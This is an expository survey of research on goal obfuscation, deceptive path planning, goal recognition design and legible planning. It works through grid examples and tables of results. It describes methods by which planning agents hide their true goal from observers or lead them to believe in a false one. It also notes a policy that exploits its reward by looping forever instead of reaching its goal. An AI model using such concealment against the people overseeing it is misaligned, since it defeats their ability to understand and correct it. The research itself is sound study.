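Any plan that achieves the true goal counts as a solution. Its quality is its *goal difference*:

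```
GD = (goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the friend) / (n − 1)
```

A score of 1 means the friend knows the goal and the adversary can't rule out any of the n candidates. A score of 0 means the friend and the adversary have the same number of possible goals left, and a negative score means the adversary has fewer left than the friend.

In the main example, a truck has to deliver two packages. There are two at factory A and two at factory B, which makes six possible pairs. The friend has a database of barcodes that shows which factory a package came from, while the adversary can't tell any of the packages apart. If the truck takes both packages from factory A, the friend knows which pair it is, but all six pairs remain possible for the adversary:

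```
GD = (6 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 1
```

If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs, and the score is (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4. These two plans deliver different packages, though. If the true goal is a particular package from each factory, no plan can score above 0.4 with these sensors, because the friend can't tell apart two packages from the same factory.

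In the small grid from earlier sections, the sensors alone can be enough to reveal the goal to a friend and hide it from an adversary. The actor starts at (0,0), with goal A at (−2,4) and goal B at (2,4). In their own grid tests, Kulkarni and colleagues gave the adversary a sensor that distinguishes vertical from horizontal moves, and the friend one that distinguishes moves up or right from moves down or left. Every shortest route to A has four steps up and two steps left. With these sensors, the adversary sees four vertical and two horizontal moves, which could equally have led to B. The friend sees two moves down or left, which no six-step route to B contains. The score is (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1, and the actor takes no extra steps. The friend may not learn the goal early, because the score is the same whether the actor goes left first or last.

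### Two ways to find such a plan

The first method is an integer program, an optimisation problem with constraints and whole-number variables, which a general-purpose solver can handle. The variables, each 0 or 1 here, represent which action the actor takes at each step, which state it is in, what each observer observes, which states are in each observer's belief, and which goals hold in at least one state of each final belief. The constraints ensure that the actor takes at most one action at a time, that each action is possible and has the right effects, that both beliefs follow from the observations, and that the true goal holds at the end. The solver maximises the number of goals in the adversary's final belief minus the number in the friend's.

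The result is the best plan for a given number of steps. But the program needs variables for every possible state at every step, so it grows very quickly with the size of the domain.

The second method extends the earlier search so that each node stores two beliefs, one for the adversary and one for the friend. The designer requires that at least k goals remain possible under the adversary's belief and at most j under the friend's, and the search stops at the first plan that meets both limits. Its heuristic adds the distance to the true goal and the distance from the adversary's belief to the decoys, then subtracts the distance from the friend's belief to the goals the actor wants to rule out.

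A plan that meets these limits has a score of at least (k − j) / (n − 1). If the candidate goals are equally likely, the adversary can identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k, and the friend can do so with a probability of at least 1/j. The 1/k limit holds only if the adversary rules out goals that don't fit the observations and treats the rest as equally likely. If the observations fit an efficient plan for one goal but only a long detour for the others, an adversary who compares the plans' efficiency could do better than 1/k.

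### How well the mixed plans work

Kulkarni and colleagues compared the integer program and the search with an ordinary planner that doesn't account for the observers. They used 30 problems in each of three small domains: the grid, a robot that pushes a box, and a robot that collects cans for recycling. Each problem had three candidate goals. The integer program achieved the highest average goal difference in all three domains, and the ordinary planner the lowest. The search was faster than the integer program and found shorter plans. The integer program does little to keep plans short, since its objective doesn't include their cost and it works with a fixed number of steps, initially 10 or 12.

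The integer program could not handle the three larger domains, so the results for those domains come only from the search. With five candidate goals and both k and j set to 3, the search failed to finish within 20 minutes on 7 of 90 problems.

| Domain | Average goal difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Logistics | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Driverlog | 0.36 | 0.26 |

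With five candidates, each goal that remains possible for the adversary but not for the friend adds 0.25 to the score, so the adversary had about one more goal to consider than the friend in Blocksworld and Logistics, and about one and a half more in Driverlog. These differences are far from the ideal in the truck example, but the search didn't require it. With k and j both set to 3, the search would have accepted a plan that left three goals possible for each observer.

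The search still scored higher than planners that only hide the goal or only reveal it. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the limits on k and j, which rule out negative scores, and report that the one-sided planners sometimes scored below zero. Those negative scores seem inconsistent with the sensors they describe. In Blocksworld, the adversary observed only the type of action, while the friend observed the type and which pair of blocks the moved block belonged to. The friend therefore saw everything the adversary saw and more. Unless the two started with different beliefs, the friend could never have had more goals left to consider than the adversary, whichever planner chose the actions.

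## How can a goal stay hidden when every action is seen?

An actor can hide its goal even from an observer with perfect sensors. Plans for different goals often start with the same actions, so an efficient actor may not reveal its goal for several steps. It can prolong this ambiguity or suggest a false goal by taking a detour, but this requires extra actions and may fail if the observer knows how the actor plans.

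### Ambiguity that costs nothing

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure how long an efficient actor can keep its goal unclear. They call a sequence of actions *non-distinctive* if it begins an optimal plan for at least two candidate goals. The *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd) of a domain is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence. If the actor follows an optimal plan and the observer sees every action, the observer will know the goal after at most wcd + 1 actions.

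On the small grid, the actor starts at (0,0), with goal A at (−2,4) and goal B at (2,4). It can go up four times before it has to turn, so the wcd is 4. In the BASH and HABS example the wcd is 2, because optimal plans for both words begin by lifting the H and putting it on the table.

Listing every optimal plan for every goal would take too long in a large domain, so Keren and colleagues find the wcd with an ordinary planner. They give it a problem with two imaginary actors, one for each goal. The actors start together, and each action they take together gets a small discount, ε. Once they separate, they can't rejoin. The lowest-cost joint plan therefore keeps them together for as long as possible. On the small grid, the two routes have a combined cost of 12 − 4ε if the actors separate after four steps, and 12 if they separate at once. The discount must be small enough that neither actor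 would take a detour to stay with the other, which here means less than 1/6. With more than two goals, the planner solves one such problem for each pair of goals, and the longest shared sequence gives the wcd.

An actor that wants privacy can use the same calculation to choose its route. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, suggest that it follow the longest non-distinctive sequence for its true goal. On the small grid, this means going up four times before turning toward A. The route is still six steps long, but the observer doesn't learn the goal until the fifth step, which leaves the actor one step from A.

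### Redesigning the environment

*Goal recognition design* changes the environment so that actors reveal their goals sooner. Keren and colleagues' example is an airport where passengers walk to either domestic or international gates. Barriers can separate the two groups early, but they shouldn't make anyone walk further. The designer therefore removes actions to reduce the wcd as much as possible without raising the optimal cost of any goal. If several sets of actions achieve the same reduction, the designer removes the smallest set.

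On the small grid, one barrier lowers the wcd from 4 to 0. It stops the actor from stepping up from the start, so the actor has to step left on its way to A or right on its way to B. Both goals are still six steps away.

The search for such changes only has to consider actions on the longest ambiguous routes, because removing any other action leaves those routes intact. In tests with a 30-minute limit, it found a way to shorten them in 47% and 21% of problems in two grid domains, 14% in logistics and 9% in a blocks world. The average reduction was about three and a half steps in the first three domains and one step in the blocks world. Many domains evidently have no action that a designer can remove without lengthening the shortest route to some goal.

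Better sensors can also reduce the wcd. If the observer misses some actions, the actor may take more steps before the visible ones identify its goal. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* reduces the number of these steps by choosing where to place sensors.

A redesign that makes efficient actors reveal their goals early can also help a deceptive actor. With the barrier in place, an observer who expects optimal behaviour becomes certain that the goal is B as soon as the actor steps right. An actor heading for A can create this false certainty by taking two extra steps. Without the barrier, it could create the same impression, but efficient actors would not have to reveal their goals on the first move. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, point out that redesign can let a deceptive actor start targeting a false goal earlier.

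*Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) allows for inefficient actors by giving them a fixed budget of extra actions. With two extra steps on the original small grid, the wcd rises from 4 to 6 because the actor can take a detour on its way to the point between the goals. It is still two steps from A when it has to turn, so the longer ambiguity doesn't bring it any closer.

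### Showing a false goal or hiding the true one

Masters and Sardina measure how close an actor can get to its goal while deceiving the observer. They call a step *truthful* if it leaves the true goal more probable than every other candidate, and *deceptive* otherwise, even if the true goal is tied for most probable.

They distinguish two kinds of deception, using terms from Bell and Whaley's general theory. *Simulation*, or "showing the false", makes a false goal more probable than the true one. *Dissimulation*, or "hiding the real", only requires that some other goal be at least as probable as the true one. Chakraborti and colleagues use the two labels the other way round. In their example, an observer wants to send an assassin to a VIP's destination. Under simulation, the observer sends the assassin to the wrong place, while under dissimulation the observer has to guess and may be right.

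The *last deceptive point* of a path is the position after which every step is truthful. Counting the steps before this point would reward an actor for walking in circles, so Masters and Sardina measure how much closer the point is to the goal than the start is. On the small grid, the start is six steps from A, so an actor that stops deceiving two steps from A has made four steps of progress, however many steps it took.

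For an observer who compares remaining costs, the map limits how late the last deceptive point can be. Let a be the distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to a false goal, and c the distance between the goals. On a shortest route between the two goals, there is a tipping point where both look equally likely. If it is r steps from the true goal, it is c − r steps from the false one. The observer ranks goals by remaining cost minus original cost, so at the tipping point:

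```
r − a = (c − r) − b
r     = (c + a − b) / 2
```

A and B are four steps apart and each is six steps from the start, so r = (4 + 6 − 6) / 2 = 2. Once the actor is less than two steps from A, A must look more likely than B, whatever route the actor took. Masters and Sardina call r the *radius of maximum probability*. With several false goals, the formula uses the one that gives the smallest value. The actual radius may be larger, because the map may have no position exactly at the tipping point.

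A distant decoy is more useful than a near one. If A lay on the way to B, b would be 10 and the radius would be 0, so the actor could reach A before the observer favoured it. If B lay on the way to A instead, b would be 2 and the radius would be 4, so the observer would favour A as soon as the actor passed B.

With equal priors, the radius depends only on which goal ranks higher, not on how confident the observer is or how far the actor is willing to walk. On the small grid, four moves up take the actor to the tipping point at (0,4), and no detour can get it closer to A without making A rank higher.

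### How much longer are deceptive routes?

Masters and Sardina compared four ways of planning a deceptive route. The simplest goes to the false goal and then to the true one. Another goes straight to the tipping point and then to the true goal. A third does the same but steps towards the false goal when it has a choice. The fourth excludes every truthful position before the tipping point and finds the shortest route through the rest.

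They tested these on 50 problems from video-game maps, with four candidate goals each. The table shows how many paths were deceptive at different stages on the way to the edge of the radius.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 25% | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 68% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Via the false goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Via the tipping point | 245.2 | 88% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
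| Same, favouring the false goal | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Same, truthful positions removed | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Visiting the false goal made the journey 74% longer than the shortest path. Removing truthful positions kept the path just as reliably deceptive, but made it only 15% longer than the shortest path. This method took about a thousand times as long to compute as the route through the false goal, though most of that time went into calculating probabilities that a planner could work out once for each map.

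At the halfway mark, even the shortest paths were deceptive in 40% of cases. Much of the apparently successful deception in such tests may therefore be ambiguity that an ordinary planner would also produce.

These results assume a naive observer who doesn't expect deception. An observer who uses only the current state will still favour B just after the actor has passed through it, although a person would probably notice that the actor didn't stop there.

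### Deception outside maps

On a map, a planner can find the point between two goals by measuring distances. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, look for similar intermediate targets in any classical domain. They test twelve methods and a baseline that achieves the false goal closest to the true one before pursuing the true goal.

Four of the methods use landmarks, the facts that every plan for a goal must achieve. The first finds the false goal that shares the most landmarks with the true goal and achieves that false goal completely. The second achieves only the shared landmarks before the rest. The third also achieves the landmarks that only the false goal needs, and leaves those that only the true goal needs until last. The fourth works through the true goal's landmarks, starting with those that most candidate goals require.

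In the other eight methods, the actor first goes to a state that lies between the goals in terms of plan cost. A *centroid* is a state with the lowest average cost to the candidate goals, and a *minimum covering state* has the lowest maximum cost. On the small grid, the covering state for A and B is (0,4), which is also the tipping point. Some versions leave the true goal out of the calculation to draw attention away from it. With only two goals, this would send the actor to the decoy itself. Others instead use states that maximise the average or minimum cost to the goals.

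Price and colleagues also define deception without a model of the observer. An action is truthful if it begins an optimal plan for the true goal from the current state, and deceptive otherwise. They then calculate three values for a complete plan:

```
deceptive quantity = deceptive actions / all actions
deception cost     = (plan cost − optimal cost) / plan cost
deception score    = deceptive quantity / deception cost
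```

An optimal plan has a score of 0. In one example, an actor has to collect keys and open locks on a grid, and an optimal plan has 24 actions. Achieving the most similar false goal first takes 48 actions, of which 14 are deceptive, so the score is 0.29 / 0.5 = 0.58. Achieving only the shared landmarks first takes 30 actions, of which four are deceptive, and the score is 0.67. The second plan scores higher despite having fewer deceptive actions because it is only six actions longer than an optimal plan, while the first is 24 actions longer.

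If every action costs 1, the plan length cancels out and the score is the number of deceptive actions divided by the number of extra ones. This makes scores hard to compare between domains. On a plain grid, every wrong move adds two steps, one for the move and one to make up for it, so any plan with a deceptive move scores 0.5. (One of the paper's worked examples gives 0.8 for a plan with one deceptive move and two extra steps, but the formula gives 0.5.) The average scores in the grid tests are all multiples of 0.05 up to 0.50, as one would expect if each of the ten problems scored either 0 or 0.5. In logistics, a truck can drive directly between any two places in a city, so a detour through a third place adds only one action, and higher scores there may reflect the road network more than the method.

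### Scores and recognisers disagree

Price and colleagues also tested the plans on two goal recognisers. Mirroring is inspired by how people recognise goals, and the other recogniser combines Mirroring with landmarks. The table gives selected results from logistics, where each of the ten problems had three candidate goals. The last two columns show the share of the plan during which the recogniser did not rank the true goal first.

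| Method in logistics | Plan length | Deception score | Mirroring | Mirroring with landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 13.7 | 0 | 44% | 40% |
| Nearest false goal first | 21.3 | 0.72 | 90% | 91% |
| False goal with most similar landmarks first | 22.3 | 0.72 | 90% | 91% |
| Centroid of all goals | 16.7 | 0.81 | 48% | 41% |
| Covering state for the true goal and the goal nearest the start | 16.0 | 0.85 | 69% | 54% |

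The best-scoring plans did not fool the recognisers the most. The centroid method scored 0.81 but did little better against either recogniser than an optimal plan, which scored 0. The plans that achieved a false goal first fooled both recognisers about 90% of the time, though they were more than 50% longer than the optimal plan.

The pattern was similar in the other domains. In the blocks world, achieving the most similar false goal hid the true goal from Mirroring for 89% of the plan, compared with 54% for an optimal plan, but raised the average length from 8 actions to 21.9. On the grid, the recogniser with landmarks failed to rank the true goal first for 85% of such a plan and 31% of an optimal one. Across all three domains, longer plans tended to deceive more. Price and colleagues suggest centroids and covering states for tasks where a shorter plan matters more than the strongest deception.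 In logistics, however, finding these states took up to two and a half minutes, while the other methods took at most a few seconds.

### Is ambiguity a form of deception?

Price and colleagues argue that an ambiguous action is essentially truthful. If the goal is A and an observer thinks it is either A or B, the observer's belief is true. Philosophers broadly agree that deception involves causing or maintaining a false belief, so only an action that points away from the true goal can mislead the observer.

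Most earlier planning work counts ambiguity as deception. For Masters and Sardina, every deception hides the truth but doesn't have to show something false. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) still lists ambiguity as one of two common types of deception. The practical argument is that an uncertain observer may do what the actor wants. If the VIP's enemy has to guess between two destinations, the enemy will guess wrong half the time.

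The two definitions give very different results on the small grid. The table compares three routes to A, using the current-state rule for the observer's beliefs.

| Route to A | Length | Deceptive steps (Masters and Sardina) | Deceptive actions (Price and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice, up four times | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Up four times, left twice | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Right twice, up four times, left four times | 10 | 8 | 2 |

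Price and colleagues' definition counts how often the actor departs from an efficient plan, not how long the observer is misled. It therefore treats the first two routes alike, although one reveals A at once and the other hides it for four steps. The third route passes through B. After the first two moves, the observer gives A a probability of only 0.02, which doesn't change while the actor goes up to B. Yet the definition counts those four upward moves as truthful, because every efficient route to A from that position includes them.

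This affects which tests are useful, though it doesn't settle what "deception" should mean. Neither a tie nor a wasted move proves that an actor caused a false belief, so a test for that has to examine the observer's beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by using "obfuscation" for behaviour that conceals the goal without necessarily misleading anyone.

### When the observer knows the method

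Misleading an observer works much less well if the observer knows how the actor plans. Suppose an actor on the small grid always visits the false goal before going to the true one. An observer who knows this rule and sees the actor head for B will conclude that the goal is A, so the deceptive route reveals the goal as clearly as a direct one would.

An observer with a copy of the program can do this without understanding the planner's method, by running it once for each candidate goal and seeing which run produces the observed actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that ordinary goal obfuscation fails against this attack. A *secure* method has to return the same plan no matter which of its protected goals is the true one. The book describes a planner that picks a random set of k goals that includes the true one, and protects all of them. Rerunning the program then leaves all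 k goals possible, even if the observer knows about the random choice.

An observer who sees every action also sees where the plan ends, so plans for different goals must eventually separate unless one final state satisfies several goals. Price and colleagues describe the method in *Resource Bounded Secure Goal Obfuscation* (Kulkarni, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) as producing the same plan whatever the goal and departing from it only at the last possible moment. On the small grid, the actor would always go up four times and then turn. An observer who knows this still can't tell A from B until the fifth step. This ambiguity, which Price and colleagues regard as truthful, is therefore more robust than a false trail against an observer who knows the method.

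### Choosing all the routes together

An ambiguous route won't hide the goal from an observer who has learned that the actor uses it only for that goal. Suppose the actor goes up first on its way to A, but always goes right first on its way to B. The step up is ambiguous to an observer who knows only the map, but after watching a few journeys, the observer will recognise it as a sign of A.

Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, plan the routes to all destinations together and assume the observer knows the whole set. For each route, they measure the distance left to the destination when the observed part first matches no route to another destination. The largest such distance is the set's *upper disclosing distance*. The cost of a set is that of its worst route compared with the shortest route to the same destination. Their algorithm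 finds either the lowest-cost set that keeps the upper disclosing distance below a chosen limit, or the set with the smallest upper disclosing distance within a given cost limit.

The solution uses two patterns. In the first, two destinations are close together, and the actor follows the same route to either one until it is near both. The second pattern hides an isolated destination by combining it with such a pair. The routes to all three first approach the isolated destination and then split, with one branch going to it and the other continuing towards the pair. An observer who sees the actor approaching the isolated destination can't tell whether it will stop there.

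The closest pair of destinations limits how long a goal can stay hidden, whatever the budget. On the small grid, routes that go up four times and then turn reveal the goal at the next step, when the actor is one step from it. No set of routes can hide the goal for longer, and these routes add no extra steps.

With four destinations on a 10 × 10 grid, Bernardini and colleagues compared their jointly planned set of routes with a set that maximised the wcd separately for each destination at the same cost. Once the observer had learned the routes, the wcd for one destination fell to 0 with the separately chosen set but stayed at 4 with the jointly planned one. On a larger 200 × 200 grid with 12 destinations, their algorithm took less than four minutes on average.

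The guarantee is only that an observer can't be certain of the destination before the disclosing distance. At least two destinations remain possible until then, but one may be much more likely than the others if the actor goes there more often.

### Observers that learn from past journeys

A planner may also face an observer that learns from past journeys. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study an actor that makes many journeys, such as a van carrying cash. The observer is a neural network first trained on ordinary journeys. It predicts the destination of each new journey from part of the route. Afterwards it receives the full route and the true destination and updates itself, while the actor learns what the observer predicted.

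Earlier deceptive planners did much worse in this setting because they kept using the same kind of route. Updating the actor's policy after every journey helps, but the actor is always responding to the previous version of the observer, and Cao and colleagues argue that this lag accumulates. Their method adds a slower update, which uses several journeys at once to find a starting policy that can adapt to the observer's likely changes. In grid tests, it kept deceiving the observer where the earlier methods failed, with competitive path costs. The method requires the actor to find out what the observer predicted, which a real opponent would have little reason to disclose.

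### Observers that respond

The observer's beliefs matter to the actor mainly because the observer acts on them. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg et al., 2025) models this as a game between an attacker and a defender. At every step, the defender places one unit of resources at one of two goals and can't move it later. The attacker tries to have as few units as possible at its true goal when it arrives. Each side knows the other is acting strategically, so the defender doesn't assume the attacker takes the shortest path.

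In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender picks the goal with the higher prior, or either one if the priors are equal. It defends that goal in proportion to the attacker's new progress towards it, and otherwise defends the other goal. Moving away and coming back doesn't count as new progress, so the attacker can't exploit the rule by going back and forth.

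Suppose the defender on the small grid applies this rule to A. An attacker heading for A will face six units there by any route that avoids B. An attacker heading for B does best going up four times and then right, because the defender spends the first four units on A and only two on B. If both goals are equally likely, the attacker faces four units on average, compared with six if the defender knew the goal. Going up first also ensures that the attacker faces no more than four units on average, since the defender has to guess the goal for four steps. Free ambiguity is therefore the attacker's best strategy here. On other maps, the attacker may have to choose at random between shortest and longer paths, and the benefit of deception depends on the map and the attacker's position.

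Suttle and colleagues let the observer block the actor's way. For example, the observer might be able to place one obstacle on the small grid, adding four steps to either the route to A or the route to B. If it thinks A has probability p, it expects a journey of 6 + 4p steps after blocking A and 6 + 4(1 − p) after blocking B, and it blocks the route that gives the longer expected journey. The actor can minimise the journey length that the observer expects, which is lowest at eight steps when p is 0.5. Or it can minimise its own journey length by making B look more likely, so that the observer blocks the wrong route and the actor still needs only six steps from the start. These objectives correspond to ambiguity and to showing a false goal, but they leave out beliefs that wouldn't change the observer's choice.

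That difference mattered in one of their two test grids, where several candidate goals lay in places the observer couldn't obstruct. Earlier methods took detours to make those goals look plausible, which lengthened the path without affecting the obstacle. The new methods ignored those goals. The new methods generally led to shorter journeys when the observer intervened during what Suttle and colleagues call the *critical deception window*, the period when both the observer's beliefs and the actor's costs are most sensitive to what happens. The window was steps 1 to 5 in one grid and 19 to 30 in the other, though there the older ambiguity method did better after step 26. Outside the window, the results were mixed, and in one grid the earlier methods did better.

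## What changes when actions have uncertain outcomes?

A classical planner can fix a sequence of actions in advance because the outcome of each action is known. In the blocks world that Miura and Zilberstein use, picking up a block always works, but a block that the hand tries to stack falls onto the table with probability 0.1. A plan with three stacking actions therefore goes as intended only about 73% of the time. Otherwise, any remaining actions no longer fit the state of the blocks, much as a software agent's next step may make no sense after a tool call returns an error.

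The actor instead needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state it might end up in. If a block falls, the actor follows the policy and picks it up again. The standard model for computing policies is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the average total discounted reward from following it, and an optimal policy has the highest value. In an ordinary MDP, the best action depends only on the current state, so the actor doesn't need to remember how it got there.

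### Telling choices from accidents

The observer now has to allow for bad luck. Miura and Zilberstein mostly use a rule that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 as a model of how people infer goals. After each step, the observer multiplies its old belief in each goal G by two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1:

```
belief in G  ∝  old belief in G × P(action | state, G)
                                × P(next state | state, action)
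P(action | state, G)  ∝  exp( β × Q(state, action, G) )
```

Q is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally for G, and β again sets how rational the observer assumes the actor to be. If the observer sees which action the actor attempted, the last probability in the first line is the same for every goal and cancels out, so the observer learns nothing about the goal from an accident. If the observer sees only the result, it has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have caused that result.

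On the small grid, with goal A up and to the left and goal B up and to the right, an actor's first step is left with probability 0.44 if it is heading for A and 0.06 if it is heading for B, when β = 1. With equal priors, a step left therefore gives A a posterior of 0.88. Now suppose that each attempted move slips to each side with probability 0.15, and that the observer sees only where the actor ends up. If the actor's choices stay the same, arriving one cell to the left gives A a posterior of only 0.77, because the actor may have tried to go up and slipped.

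### One model, several kinds of behaviour

Miura and Zilberstein's *observer-aware MDP* keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP. It adds a set of *types*, which are the possible answers to what the observer wants to know about the actor, and a function that turns the history so far into a belief about the type. The reward can depend on this belief, so a designer can produce different kinds of behaviour by changing the types and the reward.

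| Behaviour | What the observer is unsure about | Reward after each action |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Which candidate goal is the true one | Minus the distance from certainty about the true goal |
| Explicable | Whether the actor has a goal or acts at random | Minus the probability of "at random" |
| Predictable | What the actor will do next | Minus the probability that the observer's best guess is wrong |
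| Showing a capability | Whether the actor can do something | Higher when "capable" is more probable |

In the blocks world with unreliable stacking, a legible actor whose goal is to spell ARMS rather than RAMS starts by stacking the R on the A, which raises the action cost of building RAMS above that of ARMS. In another version, the observer doesn't know whether the hand can handle the oddly shaped R block. Picking up the block has an action cost of 3 for an incapable actor and 1 for a capable one, so a capable actor picks it up and puts it down again to show that it can. If the actor is rewarded only for showing its capability, it may keep repeating this. Adding the explicability reward discourages the repetition because it looks random.

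Predictability does not fit this version well because the types are fixed for the whole run. The actor would need one type for every possible course of action, and a choice of four moves at each of ten steps allows about a million. The reward in the table comes from Lepers and colleagues, who let the observer's question change at each step, so that the observer only has to guess the next action or state.

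An actor rewarded only for keeping the observer uncertain about its goal can earn that reward by doing nothing, so the designer must also include a reward for the task. Legibility also competes with the task, and *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein) proposes a method for balancing the two.

The observer in this model is passive. In one test problem, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian moves forward with probability 0.9 at each step. The legible car brakes at once and comes to a full stop to show that it has noticed the pedestrian. The simulated pedestrian keeps walking whatever the car does, though Miura and Zilberstein admit this is not strictly true of real pedestrians. A fuller model, the interactive POMDP, would let the car reason about the pedestrian's response and skip the signal when it wouldn't help, but it is much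 harder to solve.

### Why good policies are hard to compute

The usual algorithms for MDPs store one value per state. An observer-aware planner would need one for each pair of state and observer belief, and there are infinitely many possible probabilistic beliefs.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that deciding whether a policy can reach a given value is PSPACE-complete when the observer applies Bayes' rule and the number of steps is limited. To prove hardness, they use the observer's belief to store the values of variables in a logical formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that...". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The actor chooses true or false for each "there is" variable, and the "for every" variables are set at random. Each variable has its own type, and when a variable is false, the observer's probability for that type drops to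 zero. The final belief therefore shows every variable's value, and the reward is 1 if those values satisfy the formula. A policy that always earns the reward exists exactly when the formula is true.

In their tests, an exact search exceeded its limit of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory on some versions of the legible maze and of the crosswalk. A search based on random simulations improved on the ordinary policy in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the most explicable. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, round the observer's belief to points on a regular grid, so a planner can store values again. Their faster algorithm concentrates on promising states. It performs about as well as the existing approach when stopped early, and unlike that approach it has theoretical guarantees.

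### Scoring each action by itself

Faria and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the observer's history. In their *policy legible MDP*, the reward for an action is the probability of the true goal given only that action and the current state. The reward doesn't depend on earlier steps, so the result is an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. (For equal priors, *Teammates, Am I Clear?* gives the reward as the probability of the action under the true goal alone, but a comparison with the other goals must still be implied, since the reward would otherwise ignore them.) The paper reports that the method finds solutions faster than other leading approaches and is equally legible.

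The table uses the small grid to show what the shortcut leaves out. The actor takes two steps left towards A and then moves up. The action probabilities come from the formula above, with β = 1 and moves that never slip.

| Step | Probability of A from this step alone | Probability of A from all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Left again | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Up | 0.62 | 0.99 |

After the actor takes two steps to the left, an observer who has watched from the start is almost certain of the goal, but the planner scores the next step as if the observer had just arrived. The score therefore doesn't reflect whether earlier steps have already made the goal clear, so that the actor could get on with the task. It does suit an observer who only glances at the actor now and then.

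### When the observer sees only some places

Lepers and colleagues extend the observer-aware MDP to observers with limited sensors. The observer must then estimate the actor's state as well as its goal. The actor sees everything, including what the observer sees, so it can track the observer's belief and choose where to let the observer see it.

The main maze for legibility is an open space with three candidate goals, where the observer can see the actor in only one row of cells. When the goal is on the left, the legible actor heads for the leftmost visible cell instead of the nearest one, then steps out of sight and back several times before setting off for the goal. Moves in the mazes always succeed, so these tests examine uncertain observers rather than unreliable actions.

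Going back and forth increases the total reward because the reward penalises doubt at every step and a long hidden walk lies ahead. For example, if the penalty is 0.3 per step and a two-step detour would lower it to 0.1, the detour adds at most 0.6 in penalties but avoids 2 over a ten-step walk. In a smaller maze, where the goal is close to the visible row, the actor does not go back and forth. Lepers and colleagues point out that it still avoids a visible cell on the way to another goal. Staying out of sight also informs the observer, who lowers its belief in that goal when it expects to see the actor there and doesn't.

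The table compares three policies. The softmax policy is the slightly erratic behaviour the observer expects, and the efficient policy takes a shortest path. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Observer-aware policy | Efficient policy | Softmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legible, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Legible, unreliable sensor | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 |
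| Explicable | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Predictable next action | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| Predictable next state | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

Lepers and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the softmax policy, but that policy takes indirect routes, and those to the left goal cost about 50% more than the shortest one. Compared with the efficient policy, planning for the observer reduces the penalty by 13% for the two legible tasks with a reliable sensor, and by 71% for predicting the next state. The movement costs imply that the legible actor takes about 16 moves instead of 14 to reach the left goal, and about 20 instead of 12 to reach the middle one.

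With the unreliable sensor, the observer notices the actor in a visible cell only half the time. The legible actor therefore takes a longer path with more visible cells, since three chances to be seen give it an 88% probability of being noticed at least once, compared with 50% for one chance. The explicable actor instead goes straight to a visible cell that fits all three goals, which shows that it isn't moving at random but leaves the observer unsure which goal it is pursuing.

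### Policies that never finish

Once the observer is nearly certain, a legible actor receives almost no penalty for each further step, so it has little reason to reach its goal. Lepers and colleagues therefore added a small per-move penalty to the legibility reward. In their clearest example of the problem, an actor rewarded for predictability, with no per-move penalty, went to a dead end and tried to move down forever. The observer had the actor's location wrong but kept correctly predicting "down", so the actor was not penalized and never reached its goal.

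They prove that an optimal policy will reach the goal if every step before the goal incurs at least some fixed positive penalty. The rewards for legibility, explicability and predictability don't guarantee this, because their penalties can shrink to zero. MacNally and colleagues' planner had a similar problem in the BASH example, where lifting and replacing a block kept the observer convinced without penalty.

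### Legible leaders in teams

An observer who learns the goal sooner can start helping sooner. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* tests whether this earlier help makes up for the leader's detours. In each simulated team of two, the leader knows the order in which the team must complete its targets, and the follower must infer the next target from the leader's actions. The follower always pursues its best guess efficiently. The leader follows either an ordinary optimal policy or a legible one from a policy legible MDP. The researchers trained the legible policy with neural networks to work alongside an efficient partner.

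In the foraging task, the team collects six food items, and both agents must be present to pick up each one. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each kind of leader on each of seven grids, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the grids. On the 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids, they saved only about one step, averaging 38 steps instead of 39 and 54 instead of 55.

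The follower identified the next item sooner on every grid, by between half a step and one step per item on grids up to 8 × 8 and by roughly 8 to 17 steps on the larger ones. The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for the smallest grid but calls the difference significant. The 0.08 looks like a misprint, since the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.008.

In the other task, two hunters chase seven prey that flee as far as they can. In 200 simulations per condition on each of three grids, the benefit disappeared as the grid grew.

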